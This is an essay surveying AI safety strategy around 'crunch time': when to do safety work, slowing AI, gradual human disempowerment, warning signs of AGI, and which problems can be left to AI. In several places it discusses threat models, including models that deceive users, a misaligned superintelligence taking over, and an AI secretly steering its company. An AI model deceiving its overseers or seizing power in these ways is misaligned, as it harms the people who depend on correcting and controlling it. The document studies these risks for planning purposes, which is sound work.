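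Late researchers will be unable to influence some decisions. An early hint about safety can affect which kind of AI people develop, because several approaches are still open. Once one approach is widely known and nearly complete, no other has much chance of overtaking it. Late researchers might not know how to fix a model that reliably deceives its users. They might apply a patch that only makes the deception harder to detect. Or they might discover that the whole approach is wrong when they have no time to start again.

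Byrnes's last point was that the endgame might already have begun. He did not believe it had, but he was not certain, and he wanted somebody to plan for that possibility. He endorsed a more sensible version of the second argument, that some work should be done now and some during the endgame, and that people should plan for both. That version leaves open how much work belongs to each.

The point about extra staff can be put in a formula. Suppose a project contains s years of steps that have to follow one another and w person-years of work that people can divide among themselves. With n people it takes

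T(n) = s + w/n years.

If s is 4 and w is 60, a team of 20 finishes in seven years and a team of 200 in 4.3. Adding another thousand people would save less than four months. But if the field has done three and a half of the four years of sequential work before crunch time starts, 200 people can finish the rest in under ten months.

The formula overstates what large teams can do, because it assumes that people can divide the remaining work perfectly. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there is a limit to how many researchers, human or artificial, a field can use at once. Two teams that make the same discovery achieve no more than one team would. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test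 each improvement before they know what to try next. The limit rises as people invent better ways of dividing and recombining work, such as accurate simulators or well-coordinated teams of AI agents. AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than human ones, since new copies can start with everything the others know.

This helps Byrnes's case less than it first appears to, because the same limit applies to research that makes AI more powerful. Trammell shows that if better ways of dividing the work do not keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, an intelligence explosion will be slower or will not happen, and safety researchers will have more time. They would be worse off if the limit slowed their work more than it slowed capabilities research. One of Byrnes's readers thought it did, because alignment depends on a sequence of insights, while developers already have methods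 for increasing capability that they only need to scale up. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has measured these limits even for AI research as a whole, and proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem to see when the extra agents stop helping.

### Buying time and spending a lead

If researchers working shortly before AGI will be short of time, others could try to get them more. In a November 2022 post, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez urged 40–60% of alignment researchers to work on "buying time", up from the roughly 20% they thought were doing so. This work included explaining the risks to the staff of AI companies and building tests that would reveal dangerous behaviour. The three argued that a middling researcher who delayed AGI by a year would also give an extra year to the best researchers, who they thought might be 50 to 100 times as productive.

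Larsen and colleagues gave six reasons to value an extra year just before AGI. The whole field gets the year, there are more researchers by then, they understand alignment better, and the year adds to the time available for sequential work. A general slowdown of AI would also bring these four benefits, they said. The other two apply only near the end, when researchers know which design they are dealing with and have capable AI assistants. Larsen and colleagues thought such assistants might make a year of research 5 to 10 times as valuable as one in 2022. This was a guess, but if it is even roughly right, the timing of the extra year matters a great deal.

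Zach Stein-Perlman examined that question a few months later in a series of posts, *Slowing AI* (2023). He concluded that time during crunch time is, roughly, more valuable than time before it, but that how much more is unclear and depends on what the time is for. He observed that many of the differences between the two periods depend on whether the people involved realise that the end is near.

Some of his reasons hold even if researchers mistakenly think that AGI is ten years away. More powerful models will still help with technical safety research, the safety field will be larger, and it will be easier to see what the critical models will look like. A company also can't pay the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a particular model safe, until it has that model or one close to it.

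His remaining reasons depend more on people recognizing how late it is. Governments will try harder to act, and companies will take the risk more seriously, only if they believe that something important is about to happen. A strategist who does not know how late it is lacks much of the clarity that is supposed to improve late decisions. Even the alignment tax depends partly on recognition, because a company that is able to bear it may see no reason to. The case for saving political work until the end is therefore weaker than the case for saving technical work. Greater awareness also has a drawback, because more people will be trying to influence AI and each may have less effect.

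Stein-Perlman thought that slowing AI now generally does not use up the chance to slow it later. A law that slows dangerous AI today would mostly make similar laws more likely in the future. The important exception is lead time. A leading company can pause without losing first place, but it can use each month of its lead only once.

His example was a temporary ban on training runs larger than 10^25 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a run. Suppose the leader has just completed a run of that size, its rival is twelve months behind, and each company quadruples its largest run every year. The rival's largest run is then 2.5 × 10^24 operations. A twelve-month ban stops the leader from training anything larger, while the rival continues to scale up and reaches 10^25 on the day the ban ends. The ban has delayed the frontier by a year but eliminated the lead.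 If the leader later builds a model it fears is dangerous, it can no longer take a year to study the model without being overtaken.

Whether this is a bad bargain depends on what the leader would have done with its lead. Let t be the length of the ban in months, and suppose it is at least as long as the lead, L. Let r be the value of a late month compared with an early one, and p the chance that the leader would really have spent its lead on safety. The ban then does more good than harm if

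t > p × r × L.

If the lead is twelve months, r is 5, and the leader is certain to use its lead well, the ban would have to last more than five years to be the better option. If the leader has only a one-in-five chance of using its lead well, the ban would have to last more than one year. The calculation also assumes that a lead consists entirely of the size of training runs. A leader that improved its algorithms during the ban would keep some of its advantage.

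Stein-Perlman expected more expensive computing power to slow all AI companies about equally, preserving the leaders' lead, and a slower spread of ideas to hold back mainly the followers, extending it. Voluntary restraint is more likely to shrink the lead, since it appeals most to the companies that are already most careful. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists a similar worry among common objections to slowing AI: criticism will discourage the friendliest companies and let reckless ones build advanced AI first. Larsen and colleagues guessed that the leading, more safety-conscious companies were over six months ahead of less careful ones. Larsen considered the danger of losing that lead the strongest argument against their proposal.

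According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen and Kokotajlo were among six authors who proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries. Stein-Perlman had advised against adding companies at the frontier, because a few companies can more easily slow down together. The two recommendations are compatible only if somebody can make every developer slow down, in which case nobody's safety depends on the leader's head start.

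Extra time near the end can also do harm. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026), felipecalerof points out that the longer dangerous capabilities exist, the more chances thieves have to steal a model and other developers have to catch up. A pause in which nobody does useful work could leave the world worse off.

### What can wait and what has to start early

Many tasks involve both nearsightedness, which is a reason to wait, and serial depth, which is a reason to start early. The table compares the two for the human work that Tyre, Byrnes and Stein-Perlman discussed.

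| Task | What waiting adds | What extra people cannot shorten | When to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the code of the final systems | The code itself | Long test runs | In crunch time, with methods rehearsed beforehand |
| Choosing between existing safety techniques | Knowledge of the design | Very little | In crunch time |
| Conceptual research | Better examples to study | Chains of insight | Now |
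| Winning broad agreement about the risks | More persuasive evidence | Years of argument and teaching | Now |
| Building research tools | Knowledge of what to measure | Testing and debugging in use | General parts now, adaptation later |
| Recruiting and training staff | A clearer list of skills | The training | Before crunch time |
| Influencing which kind of AI people build | Better evidence about each kind | Nothing, but the choice soon becomes irreversible | Now |
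| Learning to work and rest well | Very little | Trial and error | Now |

The difficult tasks are those with a substantial entry in both middle columns. Agreement about the risks would come more easily after a frightening demonstration, but legislators who first hear the arguments that week will not have absorbed them by the next. For such tasks it makes sense to do the slow part early and leave the rest open, as BioNTech had in effect done by the time the pandemic began. Conceptual research can also be worth starting even if it is left unfinished, because later AI systems could take up an incomplete research programme, as Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*.

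Everything else can wait until there is just enough time left to finish it. To finish before a twelve-month crunch time ends, an eighteen-month training programme has to start at least six months before the crunch time begins, when nobody has yet had a reason to declare it.

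## 2023–2025: Doubts that there will be one such period, or that anyone would notice it

People who schedule their preparations around crunch time assume that it will come. Rose Hadshar (2023) examined that assumption in *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* and found that nobody knows whether it is true.

### Decisions on a timeline

Hadshar starts from the set of all decisions that affect how the arrival of transformative AI turns out. These decisions differ in importance and in how easily a person can influence them, which depends partly on who that person is, such as how many introductions separate them from the US president. Nobody can influence past decisions, and some future ones are probably out of reach too, though it may be hard to tell which.

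Hadshar's main point is that the decisions people can influence may not cluster into the dense stretch called crunch time. Nobody knows when these decisions will come, how many there will be, or whether they will come steadily or in a rush. They may also stop if an AI takeover leaves people with nothing more to decide.

Two people can also face the same decisions and have different crunch times. Suppose a parliament votes on a licensing law in 2028, and a year later a company decides whether to deploy a dangerous model. The vote has an importance of 6 and the deployment 10. An adviser to the parliament might raise the chance of a good decision by 5 percentage points for the vote and 0.1 points for the deployment. Multiplying by importance gives 0.3 and 0.01. A senior engineer at the company might raise the chances by 0.1 points and 4 points, which gives 0.006 and 0.4. The adviser's crunch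 time is therefore 2028, and the engineer's is 2029. Hadshar doubted that the timing would differ wildly between individuals, but she thought it might differ a good deal between people in government and people in AI companies.

She saw three uses for the term. It can mark when people should stop building up their position and start trying to affect the outcome directly. It can be shorthand for a long list of things that have happened and what is likely to follow. And it can help many people act at the same time, which some versions of crunch time would require.

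For the first of these uses, she liked a definition based on the term "P2B", short for "Plan to P2B Better". *P₂B*, a LessWrong post about what all planners have in common, coined the term. It is recursive because someone who gets better at planning also gets better at planning further improvements. Crunch time is the period when direct effects become more important than such improvements. This definition is useful for individuals, but it doesn't require many decisions to fall in the same period. For example, an official two years from retirement has reached crunch time regardless of what is happening in AI.

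The shorthand can mislead because it covers very different situations. A crunch time could last one day or five years, and it could involve one actor making a single decision or thousands of people each making their own. Hadshar did not work out what each possibility would mean for somebody holding back money or work, but the consequences differ a great deal.

| When the important decisions come | What happens to a reserve saved for crunch time |
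|---|---|
| In one day, when one actor makes one decision | Nobody can spend it in time, and only existing contacts and plans help |
| Over five years, when thousands of people make thousands of decisions | Its holders can hire people, commission research and correct mistakes |
| In several separate peaks | Spending it all at the first peak leaves nothing for the next |
| At different times in government and in AI companies | A single date for spending it is wrong for one of them |
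| Mostly in the past | It would have done more good earlier |
| Ever less often, as people lose influence | It loses value every year |

Hadshar gave no concrete examples of decisions, so a reader of the post supplied thirteen kinds. Most fit her picture well, including OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the choice of what to reward a model for, a new law, and a company's response when its AI behaves badly. But the reader also listed public taste, which had ignored earlier chatbots before people took to ChatGPT, and the choice of computer hardware, which may depend mostly on what happens to be practical. Nobody makes these choices on a particular day, so if much of the outcome depends on them, counting decisions will leave out much of what determines it.

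### A separate transition in each domain

Soon afterwards Hadshar described a transition with several peaks, based mainly on the ideas of Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague. *Cyborg Periods* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) divides the automation of any domain into up to three stages. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, which helps them little or not at all. In the cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths and do better together than either does alone. In the AI period, the human contribution is negligible or even harmful. The paper placed alignment research in the first stage as of early 2023, programming and trading in the second, and chess and Go in the third.

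Each domain can therefore have two transitions, and one domain may complete both before another begins its first. Some domains may never reach the AI period, and others may skip the cyborg period. Kulveit and Hadshar cared most about domains where greater ability brings greater power, including AI research, alignment research, persuasion, coordination between people, and the long-range planning needed to run a company. They noticed that specialists tend to treat the automation of their own subject as the decisive event. A scientist sees how automated research would change everything else, but may not notice that automated persuasion could make whole lines of research unpopular. People who date crunch time from the automation of AI research are open to this criticism. Their defence is that few other domains have a comparable feedback loop.

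The order of the transitions matters as well. If persuasion and cultural change came early, a powerful new ideology might lead governments to nationalise AI companies or convince people that handing power to AI is virtuous. If coordination came early, people could use fairly narrow AI tools to negotiate limits on stronger systems. Kulveit and Hadshar therefore saw more than one route to safety. People could try to automate coordination faster than the means of gaining power, or alignment research faster than AI research. They doubted that anyone could predict the order, so they put much of their hope in people becoming good at correcting course.

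A single date for crunch time helps little with this. Suppose AI takes over most AI research in 2028 but, if nobody intervenes, becomes useful for international negotiation only in 2031. A funder who wants negotiation tools ready for 2028 has to pay for them well before then, while they still work badly and the investment looks unpromising.

Kulveit and Hadshar still believed that some periods would be especially important. They expected the cyborg periods to be strange, possibly short, and high in leverage. People working with AI would be more powerful than people had been before and would know more about what very advanced systems look like. The most important safety work and the main decisions about deployment would probably come then, and once a domain entered its AI period it might be too late to change direction. On this view there would be several crunch times, some overlapping.

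Telling when a cyborg period has ended is harder than the chess example suggests. One reader cited evidence that people working with chess engines still play better than engines alone, and added that a team should never do worse than its engine, since the person can always play the move the engine recommends. But the person improves the team's play only by overruling the engine in the right positions. If human advice is worse in 99.9% of positions, the team must identify the other 0.1%. A reply suggested that if a million dollars of extra computing power would improve the play more than the human does, chess is in its AI period for most practical purposes.

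Another commenter turned the comparison into a general measure, the best way to divide a project's $1,000 budget between human and AI labour. In the human period, all of it should go to people. In the cyborg period, it should go to both, and neither share would fall to zero even if the price of that labour changed tenfold. In the AI period, moving a dollar from AI to people makes the result worse. Researchers could estimate these shares for trading firms, software companies and advertising agencies and follow them over time.

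Such figures would let outsiders date the transitions from financial records instead of impressions. But crunch time depends on who makes the decisions, and the figures would show only who does the work. A ministry could spend nine-tenths of its research budget on AI while the minister still made the decisions herself, or spend very little on AI and follow its advice every time.

### Losing influence without a decisive moment

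*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future that might contain no peak. It starts with the question of why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The other is that all three need people to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

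For more than a century, around 60% of US national income has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did the work, most of that money would go elsewhere. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to one funded by oil, which can give its citizens less attention. Culture used to have a similar safeguard, since an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reader's notes on the paper, calls this a great point. The safeguard would fail if AI systems could sustain such an ideology by themselves.

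All of this could happen without a jump in capability or an AI system plotting against anyone. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to those that do not, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Fixing one system can also weaken another. For example, if the government supports everyone who has lost their wages, citizens come to depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

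The process could look like success for a long time. Growth might be fast, crime low and entertainment better than ever, while people gradually lost their say in how things were run. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Someone watching wages for a warning would not see one until quite late.

Work saved for a later peak loses value unless better knowledge makes up for the lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues believe intervention is still possible. They propose measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, taxing AI revenue, and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. But they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule reduces profits, the more a company gains by evading it. Their remedies also require international agreements and new basic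 research, which nobody could produce quickly. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a follow-up to the paper, describes a common reply from alignment researchers, which is to leave the problem to future aligned AI systems. That plan requires people to still have enough influence by then to set those systems to work on it.

A gradual loss of human influence might still have a critical date. Kulveit and colleagues leave open whether there are tipping points beyond which that influence is badly compromised. People might not notice passing one. A reader of *Disempowerment Spirals as a Likely Mechanism for Existential Catastrophe* compared the process to a bank failure, which comes slowly and then all at once. Nobody can be sure that an institution still has a power until it tries to use it, so people may discover the loss only when an attempt fails. This suggests that governments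 should test their powers while a failure would still do little harm, for example by ordering a data centre to shut down as an exercise.

The decisive choices could also come at the beginning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, wrote in 2002 that human values might erode slowly over a long time, but that near-term choices could determine whether they did. Crunch time would then come long before any visible damage. The process might also be quick. Andrew Critch, another researcher they cite, estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. He put most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. A transition completed within ten years is not far outside the range in which crunch-time plans make sense.

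Gradual disempowerment does not exclude a sudden crisis either. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz regards gradual disempowerment as the baseline only if nothing faster and more dramatic goes wrong first. He expects it even if developers learn to align AI with its users. A planner who accepts this has to prepare for a short crisis over control of the first very powerful systems and, if people get through it, a long struggle to keep some influence.

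Petr Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Institute of Philosophy in Prague, thinks such accounts are too smooth. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he complains that every feedback loop in these scenarios makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In his view, history suggests that people would organise, both for and against AI, and that trends would stall or reverse. People also act on what they believe is coming, and a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Jedlička argues that the expectation of superintelligence could likewise cause a sharp break in society, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

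This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not notice and resist. They answer that AI companies would use their growing wealth to shape politics and public opinion. But that explains why resistance might fail, and a failed revolt would still break the trend. Jedlička does not estimate how likely a social singularity is or when it might come.

If he is right, decisions may bunch together because people expect them to. For example, if governments, companies and funders all come to regard 2028 as the decisive year, they will hurry to pass laws, sign agreements and spend their reserves that year. That crunch time would be real, and everybody would know about it, even if AI improved at a constant rate. But the danger might be greatest in a different year.

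### Whether anyone would recognise it

Hadshar gave several reasons why people might remain unsure whether they were in crunch time. The key information might be private to one AI company. Incentives, or strange things AI was doing by then, might distort people's judgement. And nobody had settled in advance which signs to look for, a question on which she had not seen any work. When a reader suggested adding a section about what people would have to forecast, she replied that it was a job for a research team. Even if some people recognised the period, others might not. A crunch time known to a single company would be very different from one known to 5% of the educated public, or to nearly everyone.

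Yudkowsky (2017) had already argued, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that general recognition would never come in time. He began with an experiment, published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke slowly filled the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

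Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone acts calm and takes the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish. He predicted that no event short of AGI itself would do the same for AI.

Yudkowsky thought experts would be of limited help. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he supervised one. Nearly everyone else knew less than they did. At one conference, where a panel had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked the panelists to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do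 within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that programs would not reach 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test understanding of ambiguous pronouns. The best recent result had been 50 to 60%, and within a few months there was one of about 70%. This was still consistent with the forecast, but Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel's confidence about the distant future did not come from any model of progress.

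He also explained why each new achievement would be open to dispute. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier for a computer than they had thought. The first impressive things that AI does will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Discounting each one is therefore partly reasonable, but someone who does so every time will never see a clear sign.

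Later events have partly borne this out. Yudkowsky imagined sceptics who, close to the end, would still point out that no AI wrote computer science papers or could hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, so the signs have been plainer than he expected, but people still disagree about what they mean. After ChatGPT came out, one reader of the essay remarked that it seemed pretty smart in conversation, which Yudkowsky had treated as equivalent to being AGI. The reader asked whether ChatGPT was AGI or only seemed smart.

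Another commenter illustrated the recognition problem with a twenty-sided die that is rolled until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is twenty rolls, no matter how many have already failed, so even a perfectly rational player will expect to wait another twenty just before the 1 appears. If AGI depends on a breakthrough that could come at any time, forecasters will be in the same position, and even a good forecast will give no warning. But much of AI progress is cumulative. If AGI instead requires a certain number of further doublings in computing power, observers can count them, provided that they know the number required and companies publish the figures.

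In a reply, Katja Grace (2021) of AI Impacts accepted that embarrassment makes people less cautious but denied that fire alarms solve the problem. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed where they were even though a smoke alarm was sounding. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and moved quickly once someone in a fire warden's vest gave them. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. Grace was unsure how well the evidence supported embarrassment as the reason people don't react. She suspected that alarms save lives mainly by waking people up, and that dormitories empty because the authorities insist on it and the noise is unbearable.

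In Grace's experience, groups respond to danger gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and the worry either spreads or fades. People became concerned about the ozone layer and genetic engineering without any single event that removed all doubt. Grace therefore rejected the argument that because there will be no alarm, people should act now as if there were one. She argued that they should keep reading the evidence while correcting for their wish to look calm.

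This is good advice for a danger that develops over decades, but it is less reassuring for a crunch time of twelve months. Public concern about the climate has been building for far longer than that and has not yet produced agreement. Grace conceded in a footnote that she was more worried about AI than most people and suspected society would coordinate too late.

Grace's more useful point for crunch time is that somebody has to build a fire alarm. A dean writes the rule that everyone must leave the dormitory on an ordinary day, when caution isn't embarrassing, and students who obey it later don't have to admit they are afraid. Grace wanted people to do the same for AI by choosing measurable benchmarks early and getting authorities to agree on the precautions each one would trigger. An AI company could also give one employee the power to halt projects. Sixteen months later, Hadshar still knew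 of no work on which signs to use, although researchers and companies began to publish some work on this in 2025 and 2026.

A purpose-built alarm can still be badly calibrated. When a dormitory fire alarm goes off, there is usually no dangerous fire, and Grace once left an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that she became fairly unconcerned. How sensitive a crunch-time alarm should be depends on how much people would lose by responding to a false one.

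### How sure a planner has to be

One of Hadshar's stronger claims is that a concentrated period of important decisions does not really matter if nobody knows about it with sufficient confidence. Taken literally, this is wrong, because people will still make the decisions, and will decide less well because they think it is an ordinary month. The claim is more plausible as one about planning, but it depends on how much confidence is sufficient.

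Let p be the probability that crunch time has begun. Suppose that switching to crunch-time plans costs C if it has not begun, and that failing to switch costs L if it has. Switching then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and staying with the old plans has an expected cost of p × L. Switching is better when

p > C/(C + L).

Hadshar contrasted a world where the probability jumps from 5% to 65% with one where it stays around 48% indefinitely. Whether the difference matters depends on the two costs.

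| Cost of switching wrongly (C) | Cost of failing to switch (L) | Probability needed | At 48% | At 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 5% | Switch | Switch |
| 1 | 3 | 25% | Switch | Switch |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | Stay | Switch |
| 3 | 1 | 75% | Stay | Stay |

If failing to switch is three times as bad as switching wrongly, the planner who is stuck at 48% already has enough confidence to switch. If switching wrongly is three times as bad, even 65% is too low. Planners at 48% and 65% should decide differently only when a wrong switch is between about 0.9 and 1.9 times as bad as a missed one.

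L is only the part of an AI catastrophe's harm that switching would have prevented. If L included all of the harm, the formula would justify almost any precaution at almost any probability. For a small charity that moves three employees to other work, L may be a tiny part of the total.

The formula also assumes that a planner must switch now or never, but planners can often wait for better information. Suppose that C is 1, L is 3, a clear answer will arrive in three months, and waiting for it adds a loss of 1 if crunch time has already begun. If the probability that crunch time has begun is 48%, the expected loss is 0.52 from switching now and 0.48 from waiting, so waiting is slightly better. The option to wait raises the probability needed for switching immediately from 25% to 50%. If a clear answer will never arrive, waiting has no benefit and 25% is enough. Lasting uncertainty, which Hadshar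 counted against the usefulness of crunch time, is therefore a reason to act on less confidence.

In the die example, the chance of a 1 within the next five rolls is always about 23%. A planner who needs 25% before switching would never switch, and would be unprepared when the 1 came. If rehearsals and ready-made plans made switching easier, reducing C from 1 to 0.8, the probability needed would fall to 21%, and the planner could act.

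Steps that several people must take together are harder. If two companies would each pause at a probability of 25%, but one estimates 48% and the other 10%, they will not pause together, even though their average estimate is 29%. A shared signal of the kind Grace wanted would be most useful here, because it could put both companies above the threshold at the same time.

An organisation also needs more confidence for some steps than for others. A foundation can draft its emergency grants when it sees only a 5% chance that crunch time has begun, since little is lost if they go unused. At 48% it can reasonably move some staff, who can return to their old work if nothing happens. But if it spends its entire reserve at 48%, there is a 52% chance that it has spent the money outside crunch time, and it can't get the money back.

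## 2025: Which problems can be left for AI systems to solve later

In *How do we prepare for final crunch time* (2021), Tyre pictured the final stretch as a sprint by human researchers with good tools. By 2025 many people planning for crunch time expected AI systems to do most of the late research. This gave them a stronger reason to wait than Ord's argument that people would aim their work better once they knew more. If AI systems will soon do a hundred times as much work on a problem as its current researchers can, most of what those researchers do now will hardly matter, however well they aim it. This reasoning applies only to problems that AI systems can solve before somebody needs the answer.

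### Months now for days later

Cleo Nardo, who writes on AI safety, described a version of crunch time in 2025 that still depends largely on human researchers. Nardo uses "early crunch time" for the period between training the first model that could cause a catastrophe if deployed carelessly and using that model inside the company, and estimates that about 90% of the real safety work will happen then. Until the model is trained, researchers can only experiment on weak stand-ins. Once they have the model and the company's actual plan for using it, a red team (people whose job is to attack a system to find its weaknesses) can test whether it can cause a disaster.

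Safety researchers' time would be extremely scarce in this interval. Nardo imagines that each day of delay costs the company a billion dollars in revenue while its rivals catch up, and that the company may employ far fewer safety researchers than the whole field does today. It would therefore be worth spending months beforehand to save days, or even hours, later.

The 90% is a guess, but it implies a rate at which preparation time can be traded for time in the interval. If three years of preparation lead up to a three-month interval, an average day in the interval accomplishes about 108 times as much as an average day before it. Three months of preparation would then be just about worthwhile if it saved one day of the interval, but not if it saved only a few hours. If the company waited only two weeks before using the model, the ratio would be about 700, and saving a little over three hours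 would be enough. This calculation crudely treats the amount of work done as a measure of its value, but it shows that Nardo's trade depends heavily on how short the interval is.

Nardo accepts that present experiments reveal little about dangerous models, but considers them useful because they save time later. Researchers learn roughly which technique to try first, build reusable software, and find out who is good at what. One reader replied that such practice can do harm. People who have spent years studying a misleading stand-in for dangerous models may reach crunch time confident in the wrong picture and miss a fatal problem, even though an ideal reasoner would never be worse off for seeing weak evidence. Nardo agreed that this was a real danger, especially for junior researchers, and recommended drawing only qualitative lessons. The reader doubted that even those would carry over to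 dangerous models. If the reader is right, the software and the practice would still be useful, but findings about which technique works better would not.

Another reader doubted that there would be a clear gap between training and use, which Nardo's estimate depends on. A company might assemble a dangerous system by gradually adding and swapping models and tools, and work out only much later at what point it had become dangerous. A company in a hurry also has a strong incentive to shorten the gap. Nardo wanted to press companies to do more safety work during it, and suggested having each deployed model do much of the safety work on its successor. But Nardo knew of no way to make a model better at safety work without also making it better at capabilities work.

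### A test for deferring a problem

In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse argued against the view, which they call "all or nothing", that alignment is the only problem worth preparing for. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence will take over and the other problems won't matter, while an aligned one can be asked to solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. They say a problem can wait if it will arrive after AI is able to deal with it, if no good opportunity to solve it will disappear first, and if early work would not change when or how people get help from AI.

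The search for new drugs meets the first two conditions. If AI will soon find drug candidates much faster than chemists can, searching by hand now matters only until that AI arrives and its discoveries far outnumber the early ones. Waiting does not make a useful molecule any harder to find. The third condition is a reason to do some related work early, because good data in a field can help developers train a useful AI for it sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse think even a few months' head start could be enormously useful when everything else is moving fast.

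A seizure of power by a small group fails every part of the test for whether a problem can be left for later. It could happen early, because AI of intermediate ability might be enough for a group that already has considerable power. Afterwards, nobody could ask a superintelligence to restore the balance, since the group would control it. The best opportunity to prevent it also comes early. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take over the government, but once it becomes clear who stands to gain, those people will resist restrictions. Early work can also affect what help the group would get, for instance by settling whether AI systems refuse to assist with a legal power grab.

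Several other opportunities disappear in the same way. The United States and China could each promise to share the benefits of superintelligence before anyone knows who will win the race to build it, because a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of everything. Afterwards, the winner would no longer have this reason to share. Machine-learning researchers could jointly refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, but they will lose most of their influence over those companies when AI can do their jobs. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

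Even excellent AI advice is useless to an official who can't get it or won't listen to it. When the paper came out, civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States and Britain could not easily use the best public models. Changing the procurement rules and building trust in the advice both take time. Somebody also has to decide whether an AI adviser will flatter politicians or question their assumptions, and whether only a few company leaders will have one.

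The test requires a planner to predict the order in which dangers and abilities will arrive, which Kulveit and Hadshar doubted anyone could do. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly allow for this. For example, they would defer most work on nanotechnology but still want a few people to become experts in it. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk* raises a possibility that their test leaves out, which is that people ought to answer some questions for themselves even if AI could answer them well and safely.

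### Where the danger might peak

In 2024, Cotton-Barratt suggested when AI would be most dangerous. He asked how the "safety tax", the amount people need to invest in safety to stay safe, would change as AI became more capable.

For existential risk, he expects the tax to be low at first. Systems about as clever as people would struggle to gain power of their own, or to run a secret laboratory with enough chips to compete with the leading developers. A system that tried to steer an AI company from within would have to hide this from the company, which can look for it. He also expects the tax to be fairly low once AI is strongly superintelligent. By then researchers, most of them AI systems, will have long practice aligning dangerous models. They may know how to build minds that think safely by design, and everyone will have a clearer idea of which approaches are dangerous. That leaves the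 period in between, when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, as the most dangerous.

Uneven automation makes the middle of the AI transition worse. Before that period, people automate each field at human speed, so no field gets very far ahead. After it, AI can probably do all kinds of research, and people only have to decide where to direct it. During it, AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research and mediocre at others. Capabilities research is likely to be one of the areas where AI is superhuman, because it has good numerical measures of success, while safety research may need a kind of philosophical judgement.

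The effect on the tax can be large. Suppose a company stays safe as long as it does one unit of safety research for every four units of capabilities research. When people do all the work, safety research takes a fifth of the company's effort. If AI makes capabilities research ten times as productive and safety research only twice as productive, the company has to put about 56% of its effort into safety. If the multipliers are swapped, it needs less than 5%.

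This complicates plans to leave safety work to AI. At the peak, AI systems are strong enough to be dangerous but may still be poor at the safety work people left for them. Cotton-Barratt concluded that people should do the political work now that would let companies and governments agree to accept a high safety tax later, and should speed up the uses of AI that would help at the peak, such as negotiation tools.

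Cotton-Barratt said he was not very confident, and he based the shape of his curve on argument rather than data. One reader questioned the decline at the far end, giving only a 30 or 40% chance that a superintelligence doing what its developers intended would, by default, be good enough at philosophy to avoid causing a catastrophe by mistake. Cotton-Barratt answered that keeping AI aligned takes a more modest skill, reasoning well about factual questions whose answers nobody can yet check. Even if he is right about alignment, the reader's estimate is a reason for caution about leaving ethical questions to AI.

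### A discount or a separate plan

Lizka Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt then applied the idea of deferral to research on AI strategy itself, asking which questions people can't "punt", or leave for later. They treat the early part of the transition as ending a month or two after the capacity for such research reaches a hundred times its present level. Their rough guess is five years from now, with a range of 1.5 to 15. They argue that strategists should concentrate on decisions people will face before then, and assume that questions about later stages can wait unless there is a particular reason to think otherwise.

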